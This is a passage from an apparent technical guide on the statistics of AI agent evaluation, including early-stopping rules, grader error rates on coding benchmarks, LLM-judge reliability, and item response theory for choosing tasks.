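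The test allows runs to depend on each other, provided that an agent whose true pass rate is no higher than the rate being tested never has a greater chance than that of passing the next run, whatever happened in earlier runs. Runs that share a session can break this condition, because a lightly loaded server may raise the chance of passing throughout the test.

A gambler who does not know the true pass probability can spread the money evenly over all the alternatives. For pass-or-fail results, this means that after s passes in n runs, the evaluator keeps every candidate value m of the pass probability that gives exactly s passes a probability greater than 0.05/(n + 1). With 12 passes in 20 runs, the interval is 28 to 87 percent, compared with 39 to 78 percent for the ordinary Wilson interval.

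The table shows how many runs each method takes to reach a given precision when the pass rate is 60 percent.

| Precision | Fixed number of runs | Betting sequence | Hoeffding sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points | 93 | about 260 | about 890 |
| Within 5 points | 369 | about 1,210 | about 4,170 |

Being able to stop at any time therefore requires about three times as many runs, even with the better method. Asiaee found that betting cut the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with the Hoeffding version. The factor here is only about 3.4, because betting saves the most runs when scores vary little, and pass-or-fail results with a 60 percent pass rate vary almost as much as possible.

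The number of extra runs is smaller when the evaluator is deciding whether the agent's pass probability is above a threshold and the true probability is far from it. If the true probability is 0.7, the betting sequence typically rules out 0.5 after about 60 runs. Wald's test takes about half as many because the evaluator has specified the alternative in advance.

### Bayesian stopping and optstop

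A Bayesian evaluator can stop when the updated distribution for the pass probability is narrow enough, or when enough of it lies on one side of a threshold. Starting from a uniform prior, 12 passes in 20 runs give an 81 percent probability that the agent passes more than half the time. The evaluator might continue until that probability reaches 95 percent or falls to 5 percent.

The updated distribution depends only on the prior and the results, so the evaluator's reason for stopping does not change it. If the prior matches the agents the evaluator tests, at least 95 percent of those declared above the threshold will be above it. This guarantee holds on average over many agents, but for an agent with a pass probability of exactly 0.5, checking the results after every run still produces far more than 5 percent false positives.

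*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that applies Bayesian stopping to whole benchmarks. It estimates a pass probability for each item, such as one question, from the repeated runs and can end the runs on that item early. It also estimates the average over the items for each combination of model and benchmark, and can end the whole evaluation.

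The estimate of the average comes from a hierarchical model, which treats the items as different but related. The model gives item i a pass probability θᵢ, where:

ln(θᵢ/(1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of passing, which is 0 for a pass probability of 0.5 and about 0.41 for 0.6. μ describes a typical item, σ describes how much items differ, and zᵢ comes from a standard normal distribution. The number of passes on each item follows a binomial distribution with probability θᵢ. An item with two passes in two runs gets an estimate below 100 percent, because the results on the other items pull it towards the average.

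After each batch, optstop draws thousands of sets of values consistent with the results and calculates the average pass probability for each set. It ends the evaluation if the narrowest range containing 97 percent of these averages is less than 5 points wide. The user can change both numbers.

A fallback rule ends the evaluation if the interval has almost stopped shrinking. The program fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and checks whether its slope is close to zero. But the slope always approaches zero as runs accumulate, because each run adds less information than the one before, so the rule can end the evaluation while the interval is still wide. Pilditch tested it with a tolerance 100 times looser than the default, and it ended every test after about a fifth to a quarter of the planned runs, regardless of the precision requested. With that tolerance and an update after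 every run, the evaluation of an agent that passes one task 60 percent of the time would stop after about 100 runs, with an interval about 21 percentage points wide. Under the default settings, the fallback would not have ended a test in any of Pilditch's main experiments.

Another safeguard covers models that almost never succeed. A long series of failures produces a narrow interval near zero, and stopping there could miss a rare success that shows a dangerous capability. When estimated performance is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to be less than 1 point wide.

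Pilditch tested this safeguard on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65 percent. Without it, the program stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7 percent. With it, the program continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8 percent. But Pilditch had set the safeguard to switch on when the estimate was below 10 percent, instead of the default 1 percent. The early estimate of 2.7 percent was above that default, so the test does not show that the safeguard would have switched on in time under default settings.

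There is no equivalent safeguard for rates near 100 percent. An evaluator worried about an agent that usually behaves well but occasionally deletes files should therefore record each deletion as a "success", so that the rate is close to zero, where the safeguard applies.

### What optstop saved, and compared with what

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings that combined three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance. The pass-or-fail settings used mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The other six used writing tasks, which Pilditch made harder by limiting the length of the answer. Each setting had about 200 items with ten runs each, or about 2,000 runs. Optstop would have saved between 57 and 97 percent of the runs, depending on the setting, and 81 percent on average. In the setting closest to a 60 percent pass rate, GPT-4o answered about half of a set of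 difficult science questions correctly, and optstop would have stopped after 815 of 1,980 runs.

Pilditch reports that the shortened evaluations led to overall conclusions equivalent to those of the full ones. All the runs took place, and Pilditch checked what the score would have been if they had ended when optstop first signaled to stop. Because the shortened results were part of the full results, the two were more likely to agree than if the comparison had been with a fresh evaluation.

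For each item, Pilditch subtracted the shortened score from the full score, and counted a setting as equivalent if the plausible range for the average difference lay within a set margin. The margin was 2 percentage points for pass-or-fail and continuous scores. Six of the nine settings were equivalent and three were undecided, including two of the three pass-or-fail settings. Pooling all nine gave an average difference of 0.03 points, with a plausible range of −0.2 to 0.3. This is good evidence that stopping early does not systematically raise or lower scores. It is weaker evidence that any one score is accurate, because positive and negative errors cancel in the average.

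Most of the savings came from the original plan being larger than necessary. Pilditch also drew random samples the same size as the shortened evaluations, without using the stopping rule. For pass-or-fail scores, the average of these samples differed from the full result by at most 1.7 points, so a well-chosen fixed number of runs would have done about as well. The advantage of optstop is that an evaluator need not know that number beforehand.

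In a separate simulation, intervals meant to contain the true average 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and to the model's indirect estimate of the population average. The indirect estimate probably explains nearly all of it. The program averages the pass probabilities of the items it has tested, while the simulation checked the result against the population the items came from. In the simulation, between-item variance contributed as much to the error as run-to-run variance, so the true standard error was √2 times the one the intervals reflected. Intervals too narrow by this factor would contain the population average about 82 percent of the time. The program can therefore end an evaluation when the average on the tested items is precise but performance on similar items is still uncertain.

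None of these savings apply to one agent repeating one task, because the program saved runs by combining about 200 items. If the agent passes 60 percent of the time, narrowing a 97 percent interval to a width of 5 points takes about 1,800 runs. In Pilditch's experiments, no item had more than ten runs, and even ten passes in ten would have left the interval for a single item too wide.

### Moving runs to other scenarios

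An evaluator can use the next run to test a different scenario instead of stopping. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) uses Thompson sampling to find serious failures with few runs. Each scenario's failure probability has a Beta distribution that starts out uniform. Before each run, the program draws a random value from every distribution and multiplies it by that scenario's impact score, which ranges from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. It runs the scenario with the highest product and updates that scenario's distribution.

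If the 12 passes in 20 runs came from one scenario and another of equal impact had never been run, the untested scenario would get the next run 59 percent of the time. That share would rise to 92 percent if the untested scenario involved an irreversible action and the tested one only a lookup. A second version of the method also uses features known in advance, such as whether a scenario involves a payment, to predict which untested scenarios are likely to fail.

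Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested both versions by replaying 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline scenarios from τ-bench. The table shows the total impact of the failures found, as a percentage of the maximum possible with the same number of runs.

| Method | 50 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs for each scenario | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
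| Highest failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with known features | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 runs, a much simpler rule that ranks scenarios by failure rate and impact achieved most of the gain. Thompson sampling had a larger advantage at 300 runs because it explores less as evidence accumulates, while the simpler rule always uses a tenth of its runs on random scenarios.

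The measure counts every failure, including repeated failures of the same scenario. A method can therefore score well by repeatedly running a few high-impact scenarios that nearly always fail, although a developer learns much less from a scenario's tenth failure than from its first. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

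Equal allocation also spent 34 percent of its runs on scenarios that never failed in the recorded data, compared with 3 percent for Thompson sampling at 50 runs. But each scenario had only about 12 recorded runs on average. After 12 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent, so some of the runs that looked wasted may have gone to scenarios that do sometimes fail.

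Concentrating runs on likely failures also pushes the overall pass rate below the agent's ordinary performance. Asiaee corrects for this by drawing some runs from the intended mix of scenarios and letting the evaluator direct the rest. The method then weights each result by the scenario's probability under the intended mix divided by its probability under the actual mix. If half of the runs come from the intended mix, no weight exceeds 2. The weighted average is correct in the long run, but with the simple Hoeffding sequence the interval is twice as wide, so the same precision takes more than four times as many runs.

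An evaluator who wants an accurate average over a fixed list of scenarios should instead give more runs to the least predictable ones. The best number of runs for each scenario is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is its pass probability, so a scenario with p = 0.6 should get about 2.2 times as many runs as one with p = 0.95. A scenario that always fails needs very few runs for this purpose, although Thompson sampling would keep selecting it.

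### A procedure for one task

An evaluator should first state the decision that the runs will inform. For example, a company might plan to use the agent if it passes often enough to save staff time. The evaluator then sets the smallest difference in pass probability that matters to that decision. If the company would clearly want an agent with a pass probability of 0.7 and clearly reject one at 0.5, the evaluator doesn't need to distinguish 0.60 from 0.62, because the company would lose little by making the wrong choice at either value.

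The evaluator next sets a maximum number of runs. With 5 percent error rates, a fixed test of a 0.5 pass rate against 0.7 takes 62 runs, and the company adopts the agent if it passes at least 38 of them. If the budget allows only 30 runs, the evaluator should decide before starting to accept higher error rates or a larger gap between the two pass rates.

The evaluator can stop before the maximum when no plausible further result would change the decision. After 38 passes or 25 failures, no possible result would change it, so skipping the remaining runs does not affect the error rates. Stopping earlier requires predicting the remaining results from the runs already made. The predictions in the table use a uniform prior.

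| Result after 20 runs | Passes needed in the next 42 | Chance of reaching 38 in total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 passes | 31 | under 1% | stop and reject |
| 12 passes | 26 | about 45% | continue |
| 18 passes | 20 | over 99% | stop and adopt |

If the evaluator stops only when the chance is below 1 percent or above 99 percent, the error rates change very little. An evaluator who expects most agents to be clearly good or clearly bad can save more runs by using Wald's test instead, with a maximum number of runs in case an agent falls in between.

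The evaluator should report the decision, the two pass probabilities being compared, the error rates, the maximum number of runs, how often they checked the results, and whether the rule or the budget ended the test. Readers need this information because early stopping distorts the observed pass rate. When Wald's test of 0.5 against 0.7 ends in favour of 0.7 after 19 runs, the agent has always passed exactly 15 of them, so the observed pass rate is 79 percent whether the agent's true pass probability is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9.

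## When the scoring sets the limit

Every stopping rule relies on the grader being right. If the grader often rejects correct work, a pass rate of 60 percent can be close to the highest possible on that task.

### How grader errors change a pass rate

Suppose an agent really solves a task in a share s of its runs. The grader rejects a share f of correct solutions and accepts a share g of wrong ones. The pass rate the evaluator should expect is:

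expected pass rate = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g

The first term counts correct solutions that pass, and the second counts wrong ones that pass. With f = 0.35 and g = 0.05, the results are:

| Runs the agent really solves | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 60% | 41% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 100% | 65% |

No agent can average more than 65 percent with this grader, so an agent scoring 59 percent can gain at most 6 points. The grader also shrinks differences between agents, with 10 points of real improvement adding only 6 points to the score. Distinguishing an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time from a perfect one therefore takes about 1,000 runs of each. With a faultless grader, 29 runs of the 90 percent agent would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure, which would be enough to show that it isn't perfect.

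An evaluator who knows both error rates can work backwards from an observed pass rate r:

s = (r − g) / (1 − f − g)

A pass rate of 60 percent then means the agent really solves the task about 92 percent of the time. But evaluators seldom know f precisely. If f could be between 0.30 and 0.40, the corrected figure could be between 85 and 100 percent, and more runs will not narrow that range.

On a single task, f often depends on the agent's habits. Anthropic describes a faulty Terminal-Bench task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests check only one location. An agent that happened to save the script there in 65 percent of its runs could score no higher than 65 percent. Another agent, equally good at writing the script, might always choose that location or never choose it.

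### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4 percent of the tasks.

In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests require a detail that a correct solution does not need. For example, the tests for a task on pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation. That name is not in the problem description, so a valid fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but its tests cover three.

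OpenAI chose these tasks because its model often failed them, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. That share is 82 tasks, about 16 percent of the 500. If no model could pass those 82 and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the previous six months, and the tests may explain part of that slowdown.

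Some models pass the flawed tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description does not ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Remembering the expected answer lowers a model's f, so the model can score higher without being better at fixing bugs.

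OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and researchers found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken (27.4 percent). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

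The share of broken tasks in a benchmark does not show how high a score can go. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had already reached 80.3 percent. If only 70 percent of its tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. On others, a model may guess or remember what the task requires.

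Wrongful rejections seem to be less common in some other benchmarks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 failed runs from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. They judged 15.3 percent of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7 percent of the runs the grader had rejected a correct result, and in 4.7 percent the task itself was broken. In one broken task, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

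If an agent had a 60 percent pass rate, all its passes were sound, and 10.7 percent of its failures were wrongful rejections, its true success rate would be about 64 percent and f would be about 0.07. The example's value of 0.35 would be extreme as an average for such benchmarks, but errors are unevenly spread. The audit found 5 wrongful rejections among 23 failures on WebArena and none among 24 on WorkArena.

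### Tests that accept wrong code

Graders also make the opposite mistake and accept wrong patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. They first used a language model to write tests for code that the original tests never exercised. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and more tests to catch those patches.

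The new tests rejected 2,184, or about 20 percent, of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. In one task, the agent has to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which put it in fifth place. If the new tests are right, at most 37.8 percent of its patches were wrong, and the original tests accepted wrong patches amounting to 16.6 percent of the total. So g was at least 0.44 for this agent, far above the 0.05 in the example. An agent that scored 60 percent on a task with g = 0.44 and no correct solutions rejected would actually solve it only about 29 percent of the time.

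The stronger tests also have faults. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the new tests required details specific to the reference solution. They corrected these tests, but the 53 tasks still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, more than twice their share. Without those tasks, agents' scores fall by an average of 11.2 points instead of 14.6, still a large drop.

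### Pass or fail is too coarse for close rivals

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks to find out why scores stop separating the best agents. They sorted agents into tiers, working down from the leader and starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the best one in the current tier.

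The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified formed a single tier. Their scores spanned 3.6 points, and the largest gap between neighbours was 1.4 points, while the test had 80 percent power only for gaps of about 6.3 points or more. Every agent still had room to improve, since none solved more than about 80 percent of the tasks and the ten together solved 91 percent.

Errors in the tests were larger than the gaps between neighbouring agents on the leaderboard. The tests by Yu and colleagues rejected 17.7 percent of the median agent's passing patches, and between 10.8 and 23.2 percent across the 30 agents. This rate varied by about 2 points from agent to agent beyond chance, while neighbours were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

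Correcting the verdicts cut the leading tier from 23 of the 30 agents to five, so better tests can identify a leading group. The correction did not settle the order of agents with close scores. It reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. More runs would help with the part of this problem that comes from chance but would not remove the errors in the tests, so Dong, Zhan and Hu also call for stronger tests and for reporting tiers instead of exact ranks.

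### Pass or fail gives no credit above the reference

A different problem arises when many agents are good enough to pass. A pass-or-fail grader needs a standard, such as a reference solution or a human result, and gives the same score to an agent that barely meets the standard and one that far exceeds it.

Dong, Zhan and Hu show this with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which contestants look for the best solution they can find to a problem too hard to solve exactly. The benchmark's official measure, the contest score, separates its top ten models into three tiers. They then regraded the same runs, counting a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all ten fell into one tier, although nearly half of all runs by the benchmark's 145 models had beaten that contestant.

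Raising the pass mark did not solve the problem, because on a fixed set of tasks each pass mark distinguishes agents within only one band of ability. When a pass required matching the contest winner, the newer models separated into two tiers, but 89 percent of the older models scored zero on every contest. A pass mark tuned to separate the older models left the ten best newer ones tied.

Their alternative is a graded score. Let J be the quantity that matters, such as a program's running time, J_base a poor result and J_ref the reference result. G is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it is not:

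score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

Suppose a program takes 80 seconds before the agent improves it, and the reference solution takes 20:

| Running time after the agent's work | Score |
|---|---|
| 80 seconds or more | 0 |
| 40 seconds | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 1.5 |
| 5 seconds | 2 |
| 1.25 seconds or less | 3 |

The score is logarithmic, so each halving of the time earns the same credit. The score should not depend on the unit of measurement, and two successive improvements should earn the sum of their separate credits. The only continuous scores that meet both requirements are constant multiples of a logarithm. Dividing by log(J_ref/J_base) sets the constant so that the reference scores 1.

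On ALE-Bench, the graded score again separated the top ten models into three tiers. The exact number of tiers is uncertain because there are only 40 contests, but the graded score gave at least two tiers in 99.6 percent of random resamples of the contests, while pass-or-fail scoring gave only one tier in every resample.

The limit of 3 is a convention that stops one task from dominating the average. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of code speed, the reference for one task is only 1.001 times as fast as the original code. Without the limit, that task would make up a third of the total score. Lowering the limit to 2 or removing it did not change the ALE-Bench tiers.

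A graded score can make otherwise useless runs useful. Suppose two agents each pass a task 60 percent of the time, but one scores 1 whenever it passes and the other scores 2. No number of pass-or-fail results could distinguish them. Their average graded scores are 0.6 and 1.2, and about 26 runs of each agent would be enough to detect the difference with 80 percent power. More runs would be needed if the scores of passing runs also varied.

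### Where the graded score did not help

The new score separated more of the top ten than pass or fail did on only two of the four benchmarks where the researchers could calculate both:

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with pass or fail | Tiers with credit only up to the reference | Tiers with the graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
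| SWE-fficiency (seven models) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's software tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

On MLE-bench, pass-or-fail scoring already separated the best agents, and a few extreme contest results made the graded score noisier. On SWE-fficiency, partial credit for results below the reference helped most. The benchmark's official score is also continuous, but it put all seven models in one tier because failed tasks dominate its average. On METR's tasks, few runs beat the reference, and the published data give no credit for doing so. Credit for beating the reference is therefore likely to help mainly when many runs already beat it.

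Many tasks also have no suitable quantity to measure. Dong, Zhan and Hu found that only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a threshold. For example, one test times a database query but records only whether it was fast enough. They found no such tasks in samples of 30 each from SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld-Verified.

They re-ran 13 of the 18 tasks with four models, three times each, and kept the quantities that the original scoring had discarded. Pass-or-fail scores could not separate three of the models. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, every run by these three passed, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9 times and the other two had 1.3 times. Over all 13 tasks, the graded results separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass or fail, and the evidence for the extra pair was borderline. The gains were clearest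 on individual tasks, which is where an evaluator repeating one task would need them.

### One language model as the judge

When no test can decide whether work is good, evaluators often ask a language model to score it. Relying on a single judge also limits how much information more runs can add. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected about 350,000 judgements of chatbot answers. Nine judges scored 42 systems from 0 to 5, where each system was a model with a particular prompt.

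Some judges consistently favoured systems that others did not. Call the variance from these preferences σ_sj², and the variance from real differences between systems σ_s². With n_i questions, n_j judges and n_r repeated judgements of each answer, the error variance of a system's score, for the purpose of comparing systems, is:

σ_si²/n_i + σ_sj²/n_j + σ_sij²/(n_i n_j) + σ_e²/(n_i n_j n_r)

The first term reflects systems doing better on some questions than on others, the third reflects combinations of system, question and judge, and the last is random variation. Adding questions reduces every term except the second. Reliability is σ_s² divided by the sum of σ_s² and the error variance, so with one judge and unlimited questions it can approach but never exceed:

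σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

This is the earlier problem of one task standing for many, with judges in place of tasks. Under a general scoring guide, the limits were as follows, where researchers conventionally want at least 0.8:

| Questions | Limit, all nine judges | Limit, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 |
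| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

The nine judges include an outdated model and one that Anand chose for being weak, so the last column better represents current practice. Even in that column, a single judge cannot reach 0.8 on MT-Bench, but five judges can with 30 questions.

How evaluators put the question to the judge matters as much. When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the limit rose to 0.986, though this estimate comes from only 11 systems and has a plausible range from 0.934 to 1. Comparing answers also biased the judges towards whichever came first. An answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second, so evaluators need to try both orders.

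Judges can score reliably and still be wrong. Anand compared judges with human experts on summaries of news articles. Going from 10 articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. These studies cover written answers, not long agent tasks. The same algebra applies to agents, but the limit could be higher or lower.

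### Checks before paying for more runs

An evaluator can first run a reference solution through the grader many times. Any failure points to an unreliable test or environment. By the rule of three, thirty passes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own computers.

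A reference solution will usually pass even an overly strict test, because developers often write the test around it. The pylint reference, for example, contains the function name that the test requires. To detect an overly strict test, the evaluator needs a correct solution by someone who has not seen the reference. The evaluator can check whether the grader is too lenient by running it on a few deliberately wrong solutions, including an empty one.

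Repeating the reference run can also cause grading errors. The post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the team behind CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, ran each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range based on those runs. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, and the grader marked tiny rounding differences as errors.

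Reading failed runs is often the easiest check. In the example at the start of this section, the agent with a 59 percent pass rate actually solved the task in 77 percent of its failed runs. Reading two failures would therefore reveal at least one wrongful rejection about 95 percent of the time. If only 15 percent of failures were wrongful rejections, the same chance of finding one would require reading about 18. Some passing runs need checking too, because failed runs can't show where the grader accepted wrong work. These judgements can be difficult. In the study by Dong, Ma and colleagues, two AI reviewers disagreed about the verdict or its cause on 74 of the 150 runs.

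Comparing different agents can also help show whether the grader limits the score. If several good agents level off near the same rate, the grader may be limiting them, or the task may be hard for all of them in the same way. If one agent scores much higher, the others have not reached a limit common to all agents. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent in the benchmark team's standard harness and 78 percent in Claude Code, so the grader was not capping scores at 42 percent. The team then corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one that nobody could complete, and the score rose to 95 percent. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20 percent, and few produced the unexpected but correct solutions that later exposed these faults.

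Evaluators who keep the full output of each run can apply a repaired grader to the old results. Yu and colleagues re-tested all 11,041 patches without running an agent again. An evaluator who kept only the passes and failures would have to repeat every run.

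## Choosing tasks for a study

Even with a sound grader, how much an evaluator learns from a run depends heavily on how hard the task is for the agent. If an agent passes a task 99 percent of the time, an improved version can raise that rate by at most one percentage point, and the evaluator will need thousands of runs to detect the improvement.

### Item response theory

Examiners have long had a way to calculate this value. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that relate the chance of answering a test question correctly to the ability of the person and the properties of the question. In a common version, the two-parameter logistic model, an agent with ability θ passes a task with probability:

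p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The task's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as the agent's ability, θ, and an agent whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the pass probability, p, rises with ability. The log-odds of passing, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal a(θ − b).

One run gives a²p(1 − p) units of information (not bits) about ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to choose test questions. The variance of the ability estimate is approximately the reciprocal of the total information from all runs.

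Single results are most informative at a pass probability of 50 percent, even though their variance, p(1 − p), is also highest there, because their greater sensitivity to ability outweighs the extra noise. A small rise in ability increases the pass probability at a rate of a × p(1 − p), which also peaks at 50 percent. Information is the square of this rate divided by the variance, a²p²(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)), which simplifies to a²p(1 − p).

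With a discrimination of 1, a task that the agent passes 60 percent of the time gives 0.24 units of information per run, close to the maximum of 0.25. A task that it passes 95 percent of the time gives about 0.05, so about five runs of that task give as much information as one run of the first.

The gap is wider when the evaluator wants to detect an improvement, because an improved agent's pass rate is even closer to 100 percent. Suppose a new prompt raises the log-odds of passing by 0.85, which multiplies the odds by 2.34. The table uses the earlier power formula, with 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance level.

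| Pass probability before | Pass probability after | Information per run before | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 0.09 | about 176 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.21 | about 90 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.25 | about 90 |
| 60% | 78% | 0.24 | about 102 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.16 | about 181 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 0.05 | about 690 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.01 | about 3,420 |

For this purpose, a 60 percent task is one of the best an evaluator could choose.

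Discrimination matters as well as difficulty. Because the formula squares the discrimination, a 95 percent task with a discrimination of 2 gives 0.19 units per run, almost as much as a 60 percent task with a discrimination of 1. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the model to six safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied widely within each one.

The formula also assumes that an agent's chance of success depends only on its ability and the task's difficulty. Real agents have particular strengths and weaknesses, so even a task of ideal difficulty cannot represent many tasks.

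### Headroom

Headroom is the difference between an agent's current score and the highest score that the task and its scoring allow. If that maximum is 100 percent, an agent that scores 60 percent has 40 percentage points of headroom, and one that scores 95 percent has only 5. Even if an intervention such as a better prompt raised the score to 100 percent, detecting the improvement would take about 150 runs of each version for the agent that started at 95 percent, but only about a dozen for the one that started at 60 percent.

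*SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) shows what happens when scores on a benchmark have too little room to improve. In the 47 tasks, an agent plans for a user whose preferences depend on the situation, such as someone who books travel differently for work and for family. An AI judge scores each plan from 0 to 1. Shah compared one way of describing the user's preferences with five alternatives, and counted a comparison as resolved if the observed difference was larger than the smallest one the study could reliably detect.

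| Model | Average score | Tasks with a perfect score | Comparisons resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.710 | 2 of 47 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.828 | 8 of 47 | 3 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.954 | 35 of 47 | 2 of 5 |

One of the five comparisons tested whether adding an example of how the user had applied each preference before helps. The examples raised Llama's score by 9.4 points, GPT-4o's by about 3 and Claude's by 0.2. Claude's scores were near the maximum and varied so little that the study could have detected a difference of 1.7 points. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take roughly 3,400 tasks of the same kind, so Shah calls for harder tasks instead of more similar ones.

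But limited headroom does not fully explain the shrinking effect, because Llama gained about a third of the points available to it, while Claude gained about 4 percent. Shah suggests that a model that can already apply a stated preference has little to learn from an example. If so, the examples might not help Claude much on harder tasks either.

Easy tasks are better for detecting some kinds of damage. Suppose an update introduces a fault that ruins half of all runs, whatever the task. On a task that the agent used to pass 95 percent of the time, the pass rate falls to 47.5 percent, and detecting the drop takes about 10 runs of each version, compared with about 39 for a task whose pass rate falls from 60 to 30 percent. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether an update has broken something should therefore keep some tasks that the agent nearly always passes.

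### When too many agents score perfectly

In *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, Choi (2026) used a simulation to measure how much information is lost when a test becomes too easy. The questions stayed the same while the average ability of the simulated examinees rose. Choi then measured the correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the top fifth, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

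| Examinees with a perfect score | Rank correlation in the top fifth | Distinct ability estimates in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.545 | 369 |
| 7.4% | 0.375 | 113 |
| 24.7% | 0.276 | 43 |

A statistical model with a fixed upper end to its ability scale produced nearly the same results as standard item response theory, although Choi had hoped it would do better. No model can rank examinees who answer everything correctly against each other, because their data are identical.

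Evaluators can give an agent the same test again, which examiners usually can't do with students. Two agents with perfect scores may differ after more runs, since an agent with a pass probability of 95 percent will eventually fail. However, this is slow compared with using harder tasks, as the table of run counts shows.

Agents with high but imperfect scores are easier to rank, because they fail different questions. In Anthropic Red Team, one of the six safety benchmarks, 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95 percent of the prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues estimated these models' abilities at 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from the logistic scale, which stretches differences near 100 percent. Scores of 95.7 and 99.9 percent are 3.8 units apart when converted to log-odds. On a benchmark with 1,000 prompts, the higher score depends on a single unsafe reply.

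Adaptive testing avoids running uninformative questions. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of ability and picks the question that would give the most information at that level. Choi simulated 400 examinees who each answered 20 questions from a bank of 60. The typical error, on an ability scale from 0 to 1, was 0.057 with adaptive selection and 0.078 with random selection. Spagliardi and colleagues reproduced the rankings of full safety benchmarks with a correlation above 0.90 using at least 80 percent fewer responses, on every benchmark where that correlation was attainable.

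Adaptive testing needs a reliable difficulty estimate for every task beforehand, which usually requires results from many earlier models. It also gives different tasks to different agents, so the evaluator cannot compare two agents task by task.

### Keeping only the middling tasks

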